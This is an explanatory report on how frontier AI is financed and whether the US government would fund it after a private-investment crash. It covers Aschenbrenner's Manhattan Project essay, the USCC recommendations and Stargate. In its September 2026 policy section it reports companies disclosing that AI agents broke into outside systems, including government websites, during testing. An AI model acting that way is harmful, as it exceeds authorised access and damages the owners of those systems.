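# Would Governments Replace Private Money for AI on National-Security Grounds?

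## How frontier AI is paid for, and how a government could pay instead

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Private companies and investors pay for most of it. The money goes mainly on chips, data centres and electricity, and income from selling AI does not yet cover these costs. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026, Associated Press) reports that three leading American developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX, have each lost more money than they have made. They can keep operating because investors and lenders expect the income to come later.

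An industry normally shrinks when it loses its funding. If those investors pulled out, AI might be an exception, because the governments of the United States and China treat it as a matter of national strength. The US government might decide that it could not risk falling behind, and fund AI itself. A market crash would then ruin many shareholders without slowing the race much. The likelihood of government funding therefore matters to anyone who expects a crash to allow more time for safety work, or who fears that it would give China the lead.

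### Where the money comes from now

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta supply the largest part of the money for frontier AI. These hyperscalers, the biggest cloud companies, spend profits from advertising, software and cloud services on data centres, which they use themselves or rent to developers such as OpenAI. The four planned $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion* (2026). Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mainly chips, buildings and power supply. AI explains most of the growth, although not all of the spending is for frontier AI.

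Until recently the profits covered the spending. S&P Global Market Intelligence now expects capital expenditure by the same four companies plus Oracle to exceed operating cash flow (the cash that the business brings in before it invests) in fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028, according to 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). After the autumn earnings reports, analysts raised their forecasts for the three years by $189 billion for spending but only $102 billion for cash flow.

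Companies borrow to cover the difference. The US Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion of debt issued for advanced computing from January to October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, adds that such debt now makes up about 31% of bond-market borrowing by investment-grade companies (those that rating agencies consider safe) outside finance. The Federal Reserve's count leaves out some privately placed debt (EconoTimes, *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026*, 2026), so the true total is higher.

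Some of the borrowing is hard to see. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, describes the usual arrangement. A group of sponsors sets up a separate company to own a data centre. That company borrows, often from private credit funds, which are non-bank lenders that negotiate loans directly. The hyperscaler takes a minority stake, signs a long lease and may guarantee part of the debt. Its rent pays the lenders, and most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the leases, contracts and guarantees of seven companies at about $3 trillion. These commitments are spread over many years, so they shouldn't be added to this year's borrowing.

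Younger companies rely on venture capital and private equity, where investors buy stakes in companies that aren't listed on the stock market. In 2025 such investors put $285.9 billion into American AI companies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The figure excludes the hyperscalers' capital expenditure and public share offerings.

Those offerings have become a large source of money. In November 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sold about $81 billion of shares in the biggest initial public offering on record. NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026) reported that around $79.4 billion of that went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that commit it to spending $900 billion on computing in the coming years, $70 billion of it within twelve months. Leaving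 revenue aside, the company's proceeds from the offering would cover a little over a year of that spending.

Adding the four sources together would count some of the money twice. When a venture fund gives money to a developer and the developer spends it on computing, the same dollars also appear in a hyperscaler's cash flow.

### What would run out first

Share offerings would probably stop first. Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, point out that AI companies' valuations swing widely and that companies can sell new shares only during short periods. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had set, but Ortutay noted that several technology companies had recently withdrawn their offerings. Venture capital tends to fall when the stock market does, because a venture fund usually needs a later share sale or takeover to get its money back.

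Risky borrowers come soon after, and they are already under strain. CoreWeave, which rents computing power to companies such as Meta, has a credit rating below investment grade, and investors sold off its bonds in October 2026 over worries about its growing debts. 董, in *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录*, relays Bloomberg's reporting that some investors had stepped back from AI debt and that bonds for American data-centre projects were yielding as much as 7.2%. Unfinished data centres are more exposed than working ones. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, writes that lenders increasingly want completed projects, faster repayment and more collateral. Brill manages bonds for Invesco, which may own this debt and gains from terms that favour lenders, but the preference fits the October sell-off.

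The hyperscalers' own cash would last longest. Brill expects their free cash flow, meaning operating cash flow after capital expenditure, to bottom out at about minus $200 billion in 2027. If nobody lent to them, they would have to cut roughly that much spending that year or take it from savings. That is small compared with the more than $1.5 trillion that the research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese cloud companies to spend in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, though the comparison is rough because the two forecasts cover different groups of companies. Still, a closed bond market would not stop Google or Meta from training new models unless their cash flow also fell or their managers lost faith in the investment.

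Both could happen, because the sources of money depend on one another. Chipmakers and hyperscalers buy stakes in AI developers, which then commit to buying chips or computing from them. Quartz (2026) reported that the BIS has flagged these circular deals as a risk. If a developer cannot raise money, it cannot pay its cloud bill, and the hyperscaler loses a customer and the value of its stake. BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul studied the boom as a contest for a few dominant positions. In that contest, companies commit too much too early, and a larger boom ends in a deeper bust, according to PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust*.

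So a crash would hit independent developers and data-centre builders well before it hit the AI divisions of Google or Meta. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) say in *Sovereign by necessity?* that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to income than almost any other industry would tolerate. Anthropic's spending commitments look like a bigger burden than its debt. It owed $6.2 billion when it sold its shares, but had promised to spend $900 billion.

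The financing gap is the difference between what frontier AI developers plan to spend and what private revenue, lenders and investors will supply. Heavy borrowing does not create a gap as long as investors buy the bonds, and at the end of 2026 they still do. If private money is withdrawn, the gap may be temporary, because a company that cannot finance a data centre may cancel it. A government would then have nothing to pay for unless it wanted the data centre built anyway.

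### Six ways for a government to pay

There are at least six ways the US government could help a developer build a $10 billion data centre, and they differ a good deal in how much private money they still require.

| Way of paying | Example | Private money still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation | Congress passes a law that lets the Department of Energy spend $10 billion, and the department builds the centre itself. | None |
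| Purchase contract | The Department of Defense agrees to buy $2 billion of computing a year for five years, once the centre is running. | Enough to build the centre |
| Loan | The government lends the company $10 billion at 4% when private lenders want 7%. | None to build; paying customers to repay the loan |
| Loan guarantee | A bank lends $10 billion, and the government promises to repay the bank if the company cannot. | The whole $10 billion |
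| Equity purchase | The government pays $10 billion for new shares and becomes a part-owner. | None for this centre |
| Tax credit | The company spends $10 billion and takes 30% of it, $3 billion, off its tax bill. | $10 billion at first, $7 billion in the end |

An appropriation is a law in which the US Congress permits an agency to spend a sum for a stated purpose. It is the simplest way for the government to pay, and most of the other ways depend on it, because an agency generally needs an appropriation before it can sign a contract or buy shares.

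A government purchase contract can help a company raise loans as well as bring in revenue. The company can show a bank five years of government orders and borrow against them, much as the owner of a leased data centre borrows against a hyperscaler's rent. This works only while banks are willing to lend for AI.

Guarantees are politically attractive because they look free. In the example above, the government spends nothing on the day it signs. But if the company later fails and the data centre sells for $4 billion, the government owes the bank the other $6 billion.

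An equity purchase finances a company only if the company sells new shares for cash. If an existing investor sells the shares, the money goes to that investor, as happened with about $2 billion of the $81 billion in Anthropic's offering. A government that takes shares in exchange for a favour, without paying cash, also provides no financing.

Tax credits suit companies that are already profitable. A developer with losses owes little or no income tax, so a credit is worth little to it unless the law lets it collect the credit in cash or sell it. The credit also arrives after the company has raised the money to build, which is what it would struggle to do in a crash.

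### Replacing, adding to and insuring private money

These instruments can serve three quite different purposes. Imagine that private investors planned to put $100 billion into frontier AI next year.

If investors who planned to spend $100 billion on frontier AI cut that to $40 billion, and the government pays the missing $60 billion, public money has replaced private money. The prediction that the race would not slow requires this substitution. If the investors spend the full $100 billion and the government adds $5 billion, public money has supplemented private money. If nervous investors spend the full $100 billion only because the government has promised to cover their losses, the government has insured them. This is called a backstop, a promise to cover losses or debts when a private borrower cannot pay.

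So far, American public money for AI has mostly been a small addition to private money. From 2013 to 2024 the federal government put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants, by Stanford HAI's count. Private investors put in fourteen times as much in 2025 alone. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that public and private research funding should work this way, as complements: the government pays for early ideas that promise no company a quick return, and companies turn the results into products. That argument is good for research but applies less well to data centres, which do the same job whoever pays for them. Past spending therefore shows that the government has not needed to replace private money in AI, but is weak evidence about whether the government could.

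A backstop is an awkward middle case between the other two. The public pays nothing as long as the backstop keeps private money flowing. If it fails, public money goes to existing lenders and doesn't fund new spending. A guarantee on last year's data centre, for example, would repay the bank but wouldn't buy next year's chips. The dispute over OpenAI's request for federal backing was partly about this kind of insurance.

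Similarly, government action after an AI crash would not, on its own, be evidence that the government was paying for AI. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, utilities and others involved in financing advanced computing, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If AI loans went bad on a large scale, the government might well step in to protect the banks, and it could do so while letting the AI developers fail.

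### What a national-security argument changes

National-security framing means presenting AI development as a matter of defence or of rivalry between states, so that ordinary commercial tests no longer decide whether it gets funded. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and an investor expects to earn back only $7 billion. The investor won't build it, but a government that thinks a lead over China is worth more than the $3 billion loss can reasonably do so, because it counts a benefit that no investor can collect.

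The framing also makes delay seem more harmful. An investor who doubts the market can wait two years and lose little, but an official who believes a rival will use those years to pull ahead sees the delay itself as a loss, and may pay more or accept a weaker case to avoid it.

The data centre still costs $10 billion, and the government has to tax, borrow or cut other spending to pay for it. Congress still has to approve the money, and once AI counts as defence, it competes for funding with ships, missiles and soldiers' pay. A security need also doesn't determine which companies survive. A government that wants the models could let a developer go bankrupt, then hire its staff and buy its chips cheaply from the creditors, in which case the shareholders would gain nothing from AI's importance to the nation.

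The national-security framing by itself fell far short in an earlier bid for federal AI funding. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, asked for federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year, reaching $16 billion in fiscal 2025 and $32 billion in fiscal 2026. The commission openly based its case on American leadership. CSIS found that actual spending in fiscal 2025 was roughly $3.3 billion, about a fifth of that year's target. Private investment was soaring in those years, which gave Congress an easy reason to hold back, and a crash would remove that reason. Still, the claim that Congress would pay in a crisis has no precedent in AI, and the request it turned down was tiny next to what the hyperscalers spend.

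A government can also use security grounds to restrict a company rather than fund it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce, treating frontier AI as a security matter, ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. The order immediately left a company with very large bills unable to sell its best products.

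### Four questions for every case

Governments and companies have announced large sums for many AI programmes, and supporters of the substitution argument cite several of these programmes as evidence. Four questions help to sort them.

1. Who pays? A president can announce a project for which private companies sign all the cheques. What matters is whose money leaves whose account.

2. How much? Many totals are ceilings or ambitions, and many cover several years. A programme of $10 billion over five years is $2 billion a year, and the sum to hold it against is the $725 billion that four companies planned to spend in 2026.

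3. Is it new public money? An agency can put an AI label on a budget it already had, or move funds from one laboratory to another. Neither gives the government any more to spend.

4. Would it still work if private investors left? A direct appropriation would. A guarantee needs a lender, a tax credit needs a company with cash to spend first, and a partnership in which companies supply the chips needs companies that can still afford them. A programme can pass the first three questions and fail here, in which case it supports the AI industry in good times and cannot replace its investors in bad ones.

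## Two calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

During the Second World War the US government built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that it ran and paid for. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted a similar government project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work, in his essay *Situational Awareness*. That November a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one.

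Neither call has yet led to any public spending on a Manhattan Project for AGI. The two documents matter because they explain why a government might pay for frontier AI. The question for this report is whether those reasons would still hold once private investors had left.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems smarter than their human supervisors. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. By his own account, relayed in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety document, and the company treated this as a leak. He then launched his own investment fund for AGI alongside the 165-page essay. He isn't a neutral forecaster, because the fund stands to gain if other investors come to share his expectations.

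He makes his argument about government in the chapter *IV. The Project*. He thinks a government project would be the right choice, but his main claim is that it will happen whether or not anyone likes it.

He expected that by 2025 or 2026, AI would bring large technology companies more than $100 billion a year and would beat people with doctorates at solving problems. By 2027 or 2028, developers would be training models on clusters of chips costing more than $100 billion, and AI agents would be taking over software engineering and other office work.

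At some point a model does something frightening, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a critical computer system by itself. Officials may also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American labs. Scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close, much as physicists came to agree in about 1940 that a bomb was possible. Around 2026 or 2027 alarm grows in Washington, and people in the Pentagon and Congress start asking whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI.

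In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the US government has an AGI project by 2028 at the latest. A few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The leading labs merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power.

He expects the government's relationship with the labs to be more like the Department of Defense's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons under contract, although he allows that the government might take ownership of the labs. The cloud companies, the labs and the government might set up a joint venture. Once the danger had passed, companies would go back to selling civilian AI, as Boeing used what it had learned from building bombers to make the 707 airliner.

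Aschenbrenner gives four reasons why the government would have to step in. First, the labs cannot protect their models against a determined Chinese effort to steal them, and only the intelligence services could provide the necessary vetting, monitoring and physical protection. Second, if superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, is the most powerful weapon, no company's chief executive should command it. Third, competing startups will skimp on safety, whereas a single project could use part of its lead over China to slow down and fix problems. Fourth, someone has to bring allies together and stop hostile states from building superintelligence, and companies can't negotiate treaties.

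These are all reasons for the government to control frontier AI, but none is that private investors cannot afford to fund it. A government could vet researchers, guard data centres and control how the models are used while shareholders kept paying for the chips. Aschenbrenner expects Congress to provide trillions because he thinks the project will be enormous, but he says little about why private funding would stop.

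### A trigger that depends on success

In an earlier chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he explains that companies keep paying for larger clusters as long as each one earns back its cost. On that basis he projected worldwide AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026 and $2 trillion in 2028, and he thought big technology companies would willingly invest hundreds of billions each.

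Near the end of his discussion of revenue, he adds that if nothing else, "the national security import could well motivate a government project". This is the closest he comes to claiming that public money would replace private money. It is a single remark after several paragraphs arguing that commercial returns will be sufficient, and he doesn't describe what would happen if they weren't.

In Aschenbrenner's story, AI alarms Washington partly because technology companies become worth $10 trillion and AI income transforms their accounts. A crash would remove that reason for alarm, and officials who always thought AI was overhyped would feel vindicated. The agreement among scientists and executives that AGI is near would also be harder to maintain, since some of the executives would have lost their companies.

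Other parts of the trigger would survive a crash. A model that can break into a power grid can still do so after its developer's shares have fallen, and the discovery of Chinese spies in a lab would be a scandal in any market. Whether the government would step in therefore depends a lot on why the crash happened. If models had stopped improving, it would have little reason to buy more of them. But a developer that had borrowed on the assumption that its revenue would triple in a year could go bankrupt if revenue only doubled, even while its models were getting better every month. A government that cared about the models would then have a good reason to step in, so the substitution argument is most convincing for this kind of crash.

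Aschenbrenner's best answer to a sceptic is that governments look passive until they act. In late February 2020, he recalls, the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks, in a response he describes as late and crude, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP, to fight Covid.

The original Manhattan Project also began badly. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the government set up a committee. Enrico Fermi, who later built the first nuclear reactor, waited months for a $6,000 research grant (about $135,000 today). Britain concluded in March 1941 that a bomb was inevitable, but the American committee ignored the British report for months. The full effort began that December. Fermi's grant was a poor guide to what the government would do later, so the lack of a federal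 AGI project in 2026 is fairly weak evidence about whether there will be one in 2028.

The Covid comparison is more useful to the substitution argument than the atomic one. No one was privately financing atomic bombs, so the government had no investors to replace. In 2020, Congress approved spending during a market collapse, and much of the money went to households and businesses that had lost their income. This is a precedent for public money replacing lost private income within weeks.

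But the falling stock market helped to persuade people that Covid was serious, as Aschenbrenner notes. A fall in AI shares would instead suggest that AI mattered less than people had thought. The harm from Covid was also visible within days, in full hospitals. If American labs cut their spending, the harm would be a weaker position against China a year or two later, and experts would disagree about how to measure it. The Covid case shows that Congress can move fast once nearly everybody sees an emergency, but it doesn't show that people would see a crash in AI as one.

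### What the Commission recommended

In November 2024 the idea reached Congress. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a 12-member body that Congress created in October 2000, while it was opening up trade with China. Michael Kuiken, a member, said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress wanted someone to keep an eye on both China and the executive branch. The Commission usually holds six hearings a year, each co-chaired by a Republican and a Democrat, and then publishes a report with recommendations. It cannot spend money or make law, and Congress can ignore its recommendations.

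The first of 32 recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. As part of this, the Commission said Congress should give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", with funding to match, for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies and others. It also said Congress should direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX" rating to items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem".

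Contracting authority matters because federal agencies mostly rely on money that Congress grants a year at a time, which makes it hard to promise a company five years of business. The Commission's wording allows an ordinary purchase contract, under which the company would still need a lender. It also allows the Pentagon to pay the company's costs as the work proceeds, as it often does when it develops a new weapon, in which case the company would not need one.

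DX is the higher of two priority ratings that the US government can attach to an order under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill rated orders before unrated ones. Large gas turbines, which many new data centres need for power, recently had waiting times of up to six years. With a DX rating, a data centre could get its turbine before a utility that had ordered one years earlier.

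It would still have to pay for the turbine. The rating helps when there is plenty of money but not enough equipment, as has been the case during the boom. In a crash, companies would cancel orders and the queue would shorten by itself. The right to buy chips first would be worth very little to a developer that had run out of cash.

The Commission named no sum. *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong's report for Reuters, says it stressed partnerships between government and companies but gave no specific investment strategies. The comparison with the Manhattan Project doesn't establish a sum either. At its peak the project took about 0.4% of GDP, by Aschenbrenner's figures, or about $100 billion a year today, which is much less than the hyperscalers' $725 billion for 2026. Congress could follow the recommendation exactly and spend either $5 billion or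 $500 billion a year.

Kuiken and Randall Schriver, then the vice chair, gave their reasons in an interview with Axios soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American developers in January 2025. Kuiken said that everyone in the field seemed to be heading for AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, arguing that China might be further ahead than anyone knew and that the United States shouldn't wait for its intelligence agencies to find out. The government would contract with AI companies, as it had with industry for the Manhattan and Apollo projects. The commissioners had left the details to the executive branch.

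Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken agreed there were risks but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese government. Schriver was more worried about complacency. None of the ten recommendations the Commission singled out as most important deals with keeping AGI under human control.

Neither man argued that private investors would fail to fund AGI, which would have been an odd claim in 2024 and early 2025, when investment was rising so fast. The commissioners wanted to go faster than the market. They asked Congress to supplement private money and did not say what Congress should do if that money disappeared.

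### Was China racing?

On the day the Commission published its report, the journalist Garrison Lovely objected that it contained no evidence that China was racing to AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, had told Reuters that China was. Lovely went through the 793 pages and found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in passages recommending that the United States build it.

In its public 2017 national plan for AI, China aimed to lead the world by 2030 and build an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely considered this a normal target for industrial growth and far too modest for a country expecting AGI. He compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

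Lovely also found basic mistakes. The Commission referred several times to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and called OpenAI a model. Its definition of AGI covered systems "as good as or better than" people but then required them to "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that equals people at everything would meet the first half of that definition and fail the second, so the people running a project on those terms would not know when it was finished.

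The Commission's findings fit his complaint fairly well. It reported that the United States led in AI models and total computing power, and that with its allies it had an advantage in advanced chips. Data was the only area where it found that each country had some advantages. A country that is ahead may still want to move faster, but its need to do so is less urgent.

One reasonable reply is that a plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, since almost everyone has changed their mind about AI since then. A Chinese AGI programme might well be secret, and the mistakes about product names don't affect whether AGI would shift the balance of power. Kuiken's argument that the country should expect to be surprised doesn't depend on evidence of a race, because he was proposing insurance. Lovely answered a similar point by saying that if a commission devoted to watching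 China could find no evidence, that was informative. However, the commissioners receive classified briefings, so they may have seen evidence they could not print.

Lovely argued more convincingly about the published evidence. Kuiken's case for caution can still hold, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend. The possibility of a surprise would justify better intelligence on Chinese labs at least as easily as a trillion-dollar cluster, and the intelligence would cost a small fraction as much.

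By late 2026 there was firmer evidence that Chinese AI was a serious competitor, although the evidence was more about commercial products than a secret AGI project. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are cheap and nearly as good as the best. Its first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative. The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a crash that slowed American labs would probably also slow their Chinese rivals, and Washington would have less reason to rush in with public money.

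### What happened to the recommendation

The USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) lists its ten most important recommendations, and none of the public ones repeats the call for an AGI project. One, on competition with China in advanced technology, is classified and could contain a successor to the 2024 proposal. The Commission wanted Congress to replace sales of AI chips to China with rental through the cloud, which would let the United States cut off access. Its ambitious national goal that year was in quantum computing, called "Quantum First", with a deadline of 2030.

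The Commission came closest to arguing that public money should substitute for private money in its 2025 recommendation on biotechnology. It said that the industry, outside pharmaceuticals, faced a shortage of finance that threatened American competitiveness. It recommended that the Department of Energy's loan office offer direct loans and loan guarantees to biotechnology projects, that Congress appropriate money for the upfront cost of the loans, and that federal agencies commit to buying the products for several years.

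So the Commission is willing to ask the government to fill a financing gap on security grounds, and it might well do the same for AI after a crash. But for biotechnology it mostly proposed loans, guarantees and purchases, which suit companies that have likely customers and need modest sums. A loan to an AI developer that had just lost its investors would be much riskier.

In 2026 the Commission shifted its attention towards how China uses AI. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff working paper published in March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but argues that China can build an advantage from open models and the data its factories produce. Limits on China's access to chips might not prevent this. In August the Commission published a report on Chinese data policy, and Kuiken told Reuters that a national data strategy was the Commission's most important recommendation.

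The annual report followed on 18 November with 30 recommendations, ten of them marked as key, according to Radio Free Asia. The two technology chapters of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. If the main danger is that Chinese factories put AI to better use, funding an American lab's next training run does relatively little to reduce it.

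Congress hasn't set up the project. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a running assessment of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, Philipp Dubach (2026) found that by 21 May 2026 Congress had not appropriated the trillions and the government had not used the Defense Production Act, the law behind the DX rating, for an AGI project. Dubach also notes that President Trump's Genesis Mission order of November 2025 borrowed the language of the Manhattan Project, but the labs did not merge.

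### The forecasts in late 2026

Aschenbrenner was much better at predicting technology than politics. Dubach credits him with foreseeing models that improve their answers by thinking for longer, a few months before OpenAI released the first of them. He expected AI to master GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, within a generation or two of models. The best score was 60% when he wrote, and by May 2026 it was above 94%. He also predicted early that electricity would limit the growth of American data centres and that developers would turn to natural gas.

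His estimates of investment seemed extravagant in 2024 but may have been too low. He projected about $500 billion worldwide for 2026, and the hyperscalers alone planned to spend nearly 50% more than that, though not all of it on AI. He had wondered whether the largest clusters would require a national consortium. So far private investors have provided the money without one, which is a large part of why the US government has not had to find trillions of dollars.

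Political events have mostly contradicted Aschenbrenner's forecasts. He expected the government to guard AI like a weapon, but it has often treated AI as an export. In November 2025 the Trump administration authorised the sale of 70,000 advanced Nvidia chips to companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The following month Trump announced that Nvidia could sell a class of powerful chips to China if the government received 25% of the revenue. The coalition of democracies hasn't formed either. These forecasts extend to 2028, and Dubach considers the verdict provisional.

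Something like the predicted alarm came on schedule in the autumn of 2026, which provided an early test. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a month in which a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI threatened human survival, and companies disclosed that AI agents had broken into outside systems, including government websites, during testing. These events were close to the kind of demonstration that Aschenbrenner thought would lead to a project.

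It led to calls for less AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Earlier in September, Trump had called the safety warnings a "hoax", but on 29 September he signed an accord on the safety of frontier models with the heads of the leading companies. In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to speed up two AI safety bills.

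One month isn't much evidence, and Aschenbrenner could fairly point out that the Manhattan Project also began with a committee. But he assumed that frightened officials would want to build AGI faster and under their own control. In September, fear led instead to a voluntary agreement on restraint, which the government signed. If a crash came while the government favored restraint, some officials would probably welcome the slowdown and see no need to pay to reverse it.

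The proposals before Congress since then have been about how it should organise itself. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) says Congress and the president are far from agreeing on the government's role in AI, and asks for a bipartisan commission to work it out. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) proposes a committee of both chambers because AI is starting to automate AI research. Either body could eventually recommend public funding, but it could not provide the money in the weeks after a crash, when developers would need to pay their bills.

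### Making a single project safe

If the government took over frontier AI, it would control the work as well as fund it, and several writers have considered how to make that less dangerous. Aschenbrenner isn't confident that a government project would handle safety well, but he thinks it would do better than competing startups. He suggests that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, since the original Manhattan Project was hidden even from the vice president. He also wants the United States to share the benefits of peaceful AI with countries that agree not to build superintelligence, on the model of the nuclear non-proliferation treaty.

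*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a more drastic case, in which the government has brought all AGI development into one project under its direct control. The Defense Production Act may allow this, since it lets the president control the distribution of materials and compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence. But the Act works only on companies that have something to deliver. The government can use it to make a cloud company put a federal contract ahead of its other customers, but must still pay the company for the work, and cannot use it to force a pension fund to buy the company's bonds.

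Secrecy would be harder than it was in the 1940s. Dubach points out that atomic bombs need uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which states could guard, whereas anyone who steals a trained model's file can copy it without limit. Security could also make the project more expensive. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a project built from today's supply chains would risk putting Chinese sabotage or surveillance devices inside the data centres that hold the country's most sensitive technology. Most of the advanced chips come from Taiwan, and moving production to the United States would take years. A government that bought a bankrupt developer's data centre cheaply might therefore have to replace much of its equipment.

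A single project would probably also be fast. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates that it would cost less per year, as a share of GDP, than NASA did in the Apollo era, and that just pooling the computing power companies already own would bring the growth of training runs forward by about a year. After a crash, then, the government wouldn't have to replace everything investors used to spend. It could let most of the industry shrink, gather the surviving chips in one place and still train a larger model than any single company had managed. For people who hope a crash would give safety work more time, this would be the worst way for government money to replace private money.

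## Stargate: a private investment announced at the White House

On 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, President Trump announced Stargate, a plan for companies and investors to spend $500 billion over four years building data centres for OpenAI. That is $125 billion a year, slightly more than a Manhattan Project on the original scale would cost today. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of the cloud company Oracle appeared with Trump at the White House.

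In OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), OpenAI and SoftBank promised American leadership in AI, hundreds of thousands of jobs and "a strategic capability to protect the national security of America and its allies". They described their own investment in national-security terms and did not ask for public money. Stargate would be a new company with four initial shareholders: SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations.

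Trump endorsed the project and promised to help with electricity. Fortune (2025) reported that he would issue executive orders to make sure the new data centres had enough power. The government can also help with land. The biggest campus now planned for OpenAI, in Pike County, Ohio, is on and around a site where the government once enriched uranium. Like a DX rating, permits and land save a developer time, but the developer still has to find the money.

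Local governments have offered tax breaks. Terms that Pike County (2026) put out for public comment in November would exempt each data-centre building at the Ohio site from property tax for 15 years. In return, the developer would pay the county and its schools $1.5 billion if it built all 17 buildings. Only $120 million of that is guaranteed. The rest depends on how many buildings the developer completes, so the county would lose most of the money if investors pulled out.

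### Did the partners have the money?

Elon Musk, who owned the rival developer xAI and was suing OpenAI, wrote on X within hours that the partners didn't have the money. He claimed SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Musk had an interest in embarrassing OpenAI, but it was fair to ask whether the partners had the money, because they had said they would start deploying $100 billion "immediately" while they were still choosing sites and finalising agreements.

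Developers raise money for data centres site by site, largely from lenders, so the partners did not need to have all $500 billion at the outset. The headline figure is therefore a forecast of how much those lenders will be willing to lend. In September 2025, SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle named five more sites, which brought their plans to nearly 7 gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years (SoftBank, 2025). They expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 gigawatts by the end of that year.

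The financings that can be traced to particular sites are much smaller. CommercialSearch's *Related, Blackstone Obtain $16B for Michigan Oracle Project* describes three: a $15 billion campus in Abilene, Texas, an $18 billion one in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, and a $16 billion one in Saline Township, Michigan. Together they cost $49 billion, about a tenth of the original promise. These prices probably leave out most of the chips, since the partners' totals imply about $50 billion per gigawatt and the Michigan campus will have more than a gigawatt for $16 billion.

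Oracle has taken on much of the remaining cost. It has a contract to supply OpenAI with $300 billion of computing over five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). In November 2026 it raised about $9.9 billion by selling shares and $10 billion by selling bonds that pay between 7% and 8.65%. Oracle then said it had secured all the funding it needed to fulfil the contract.

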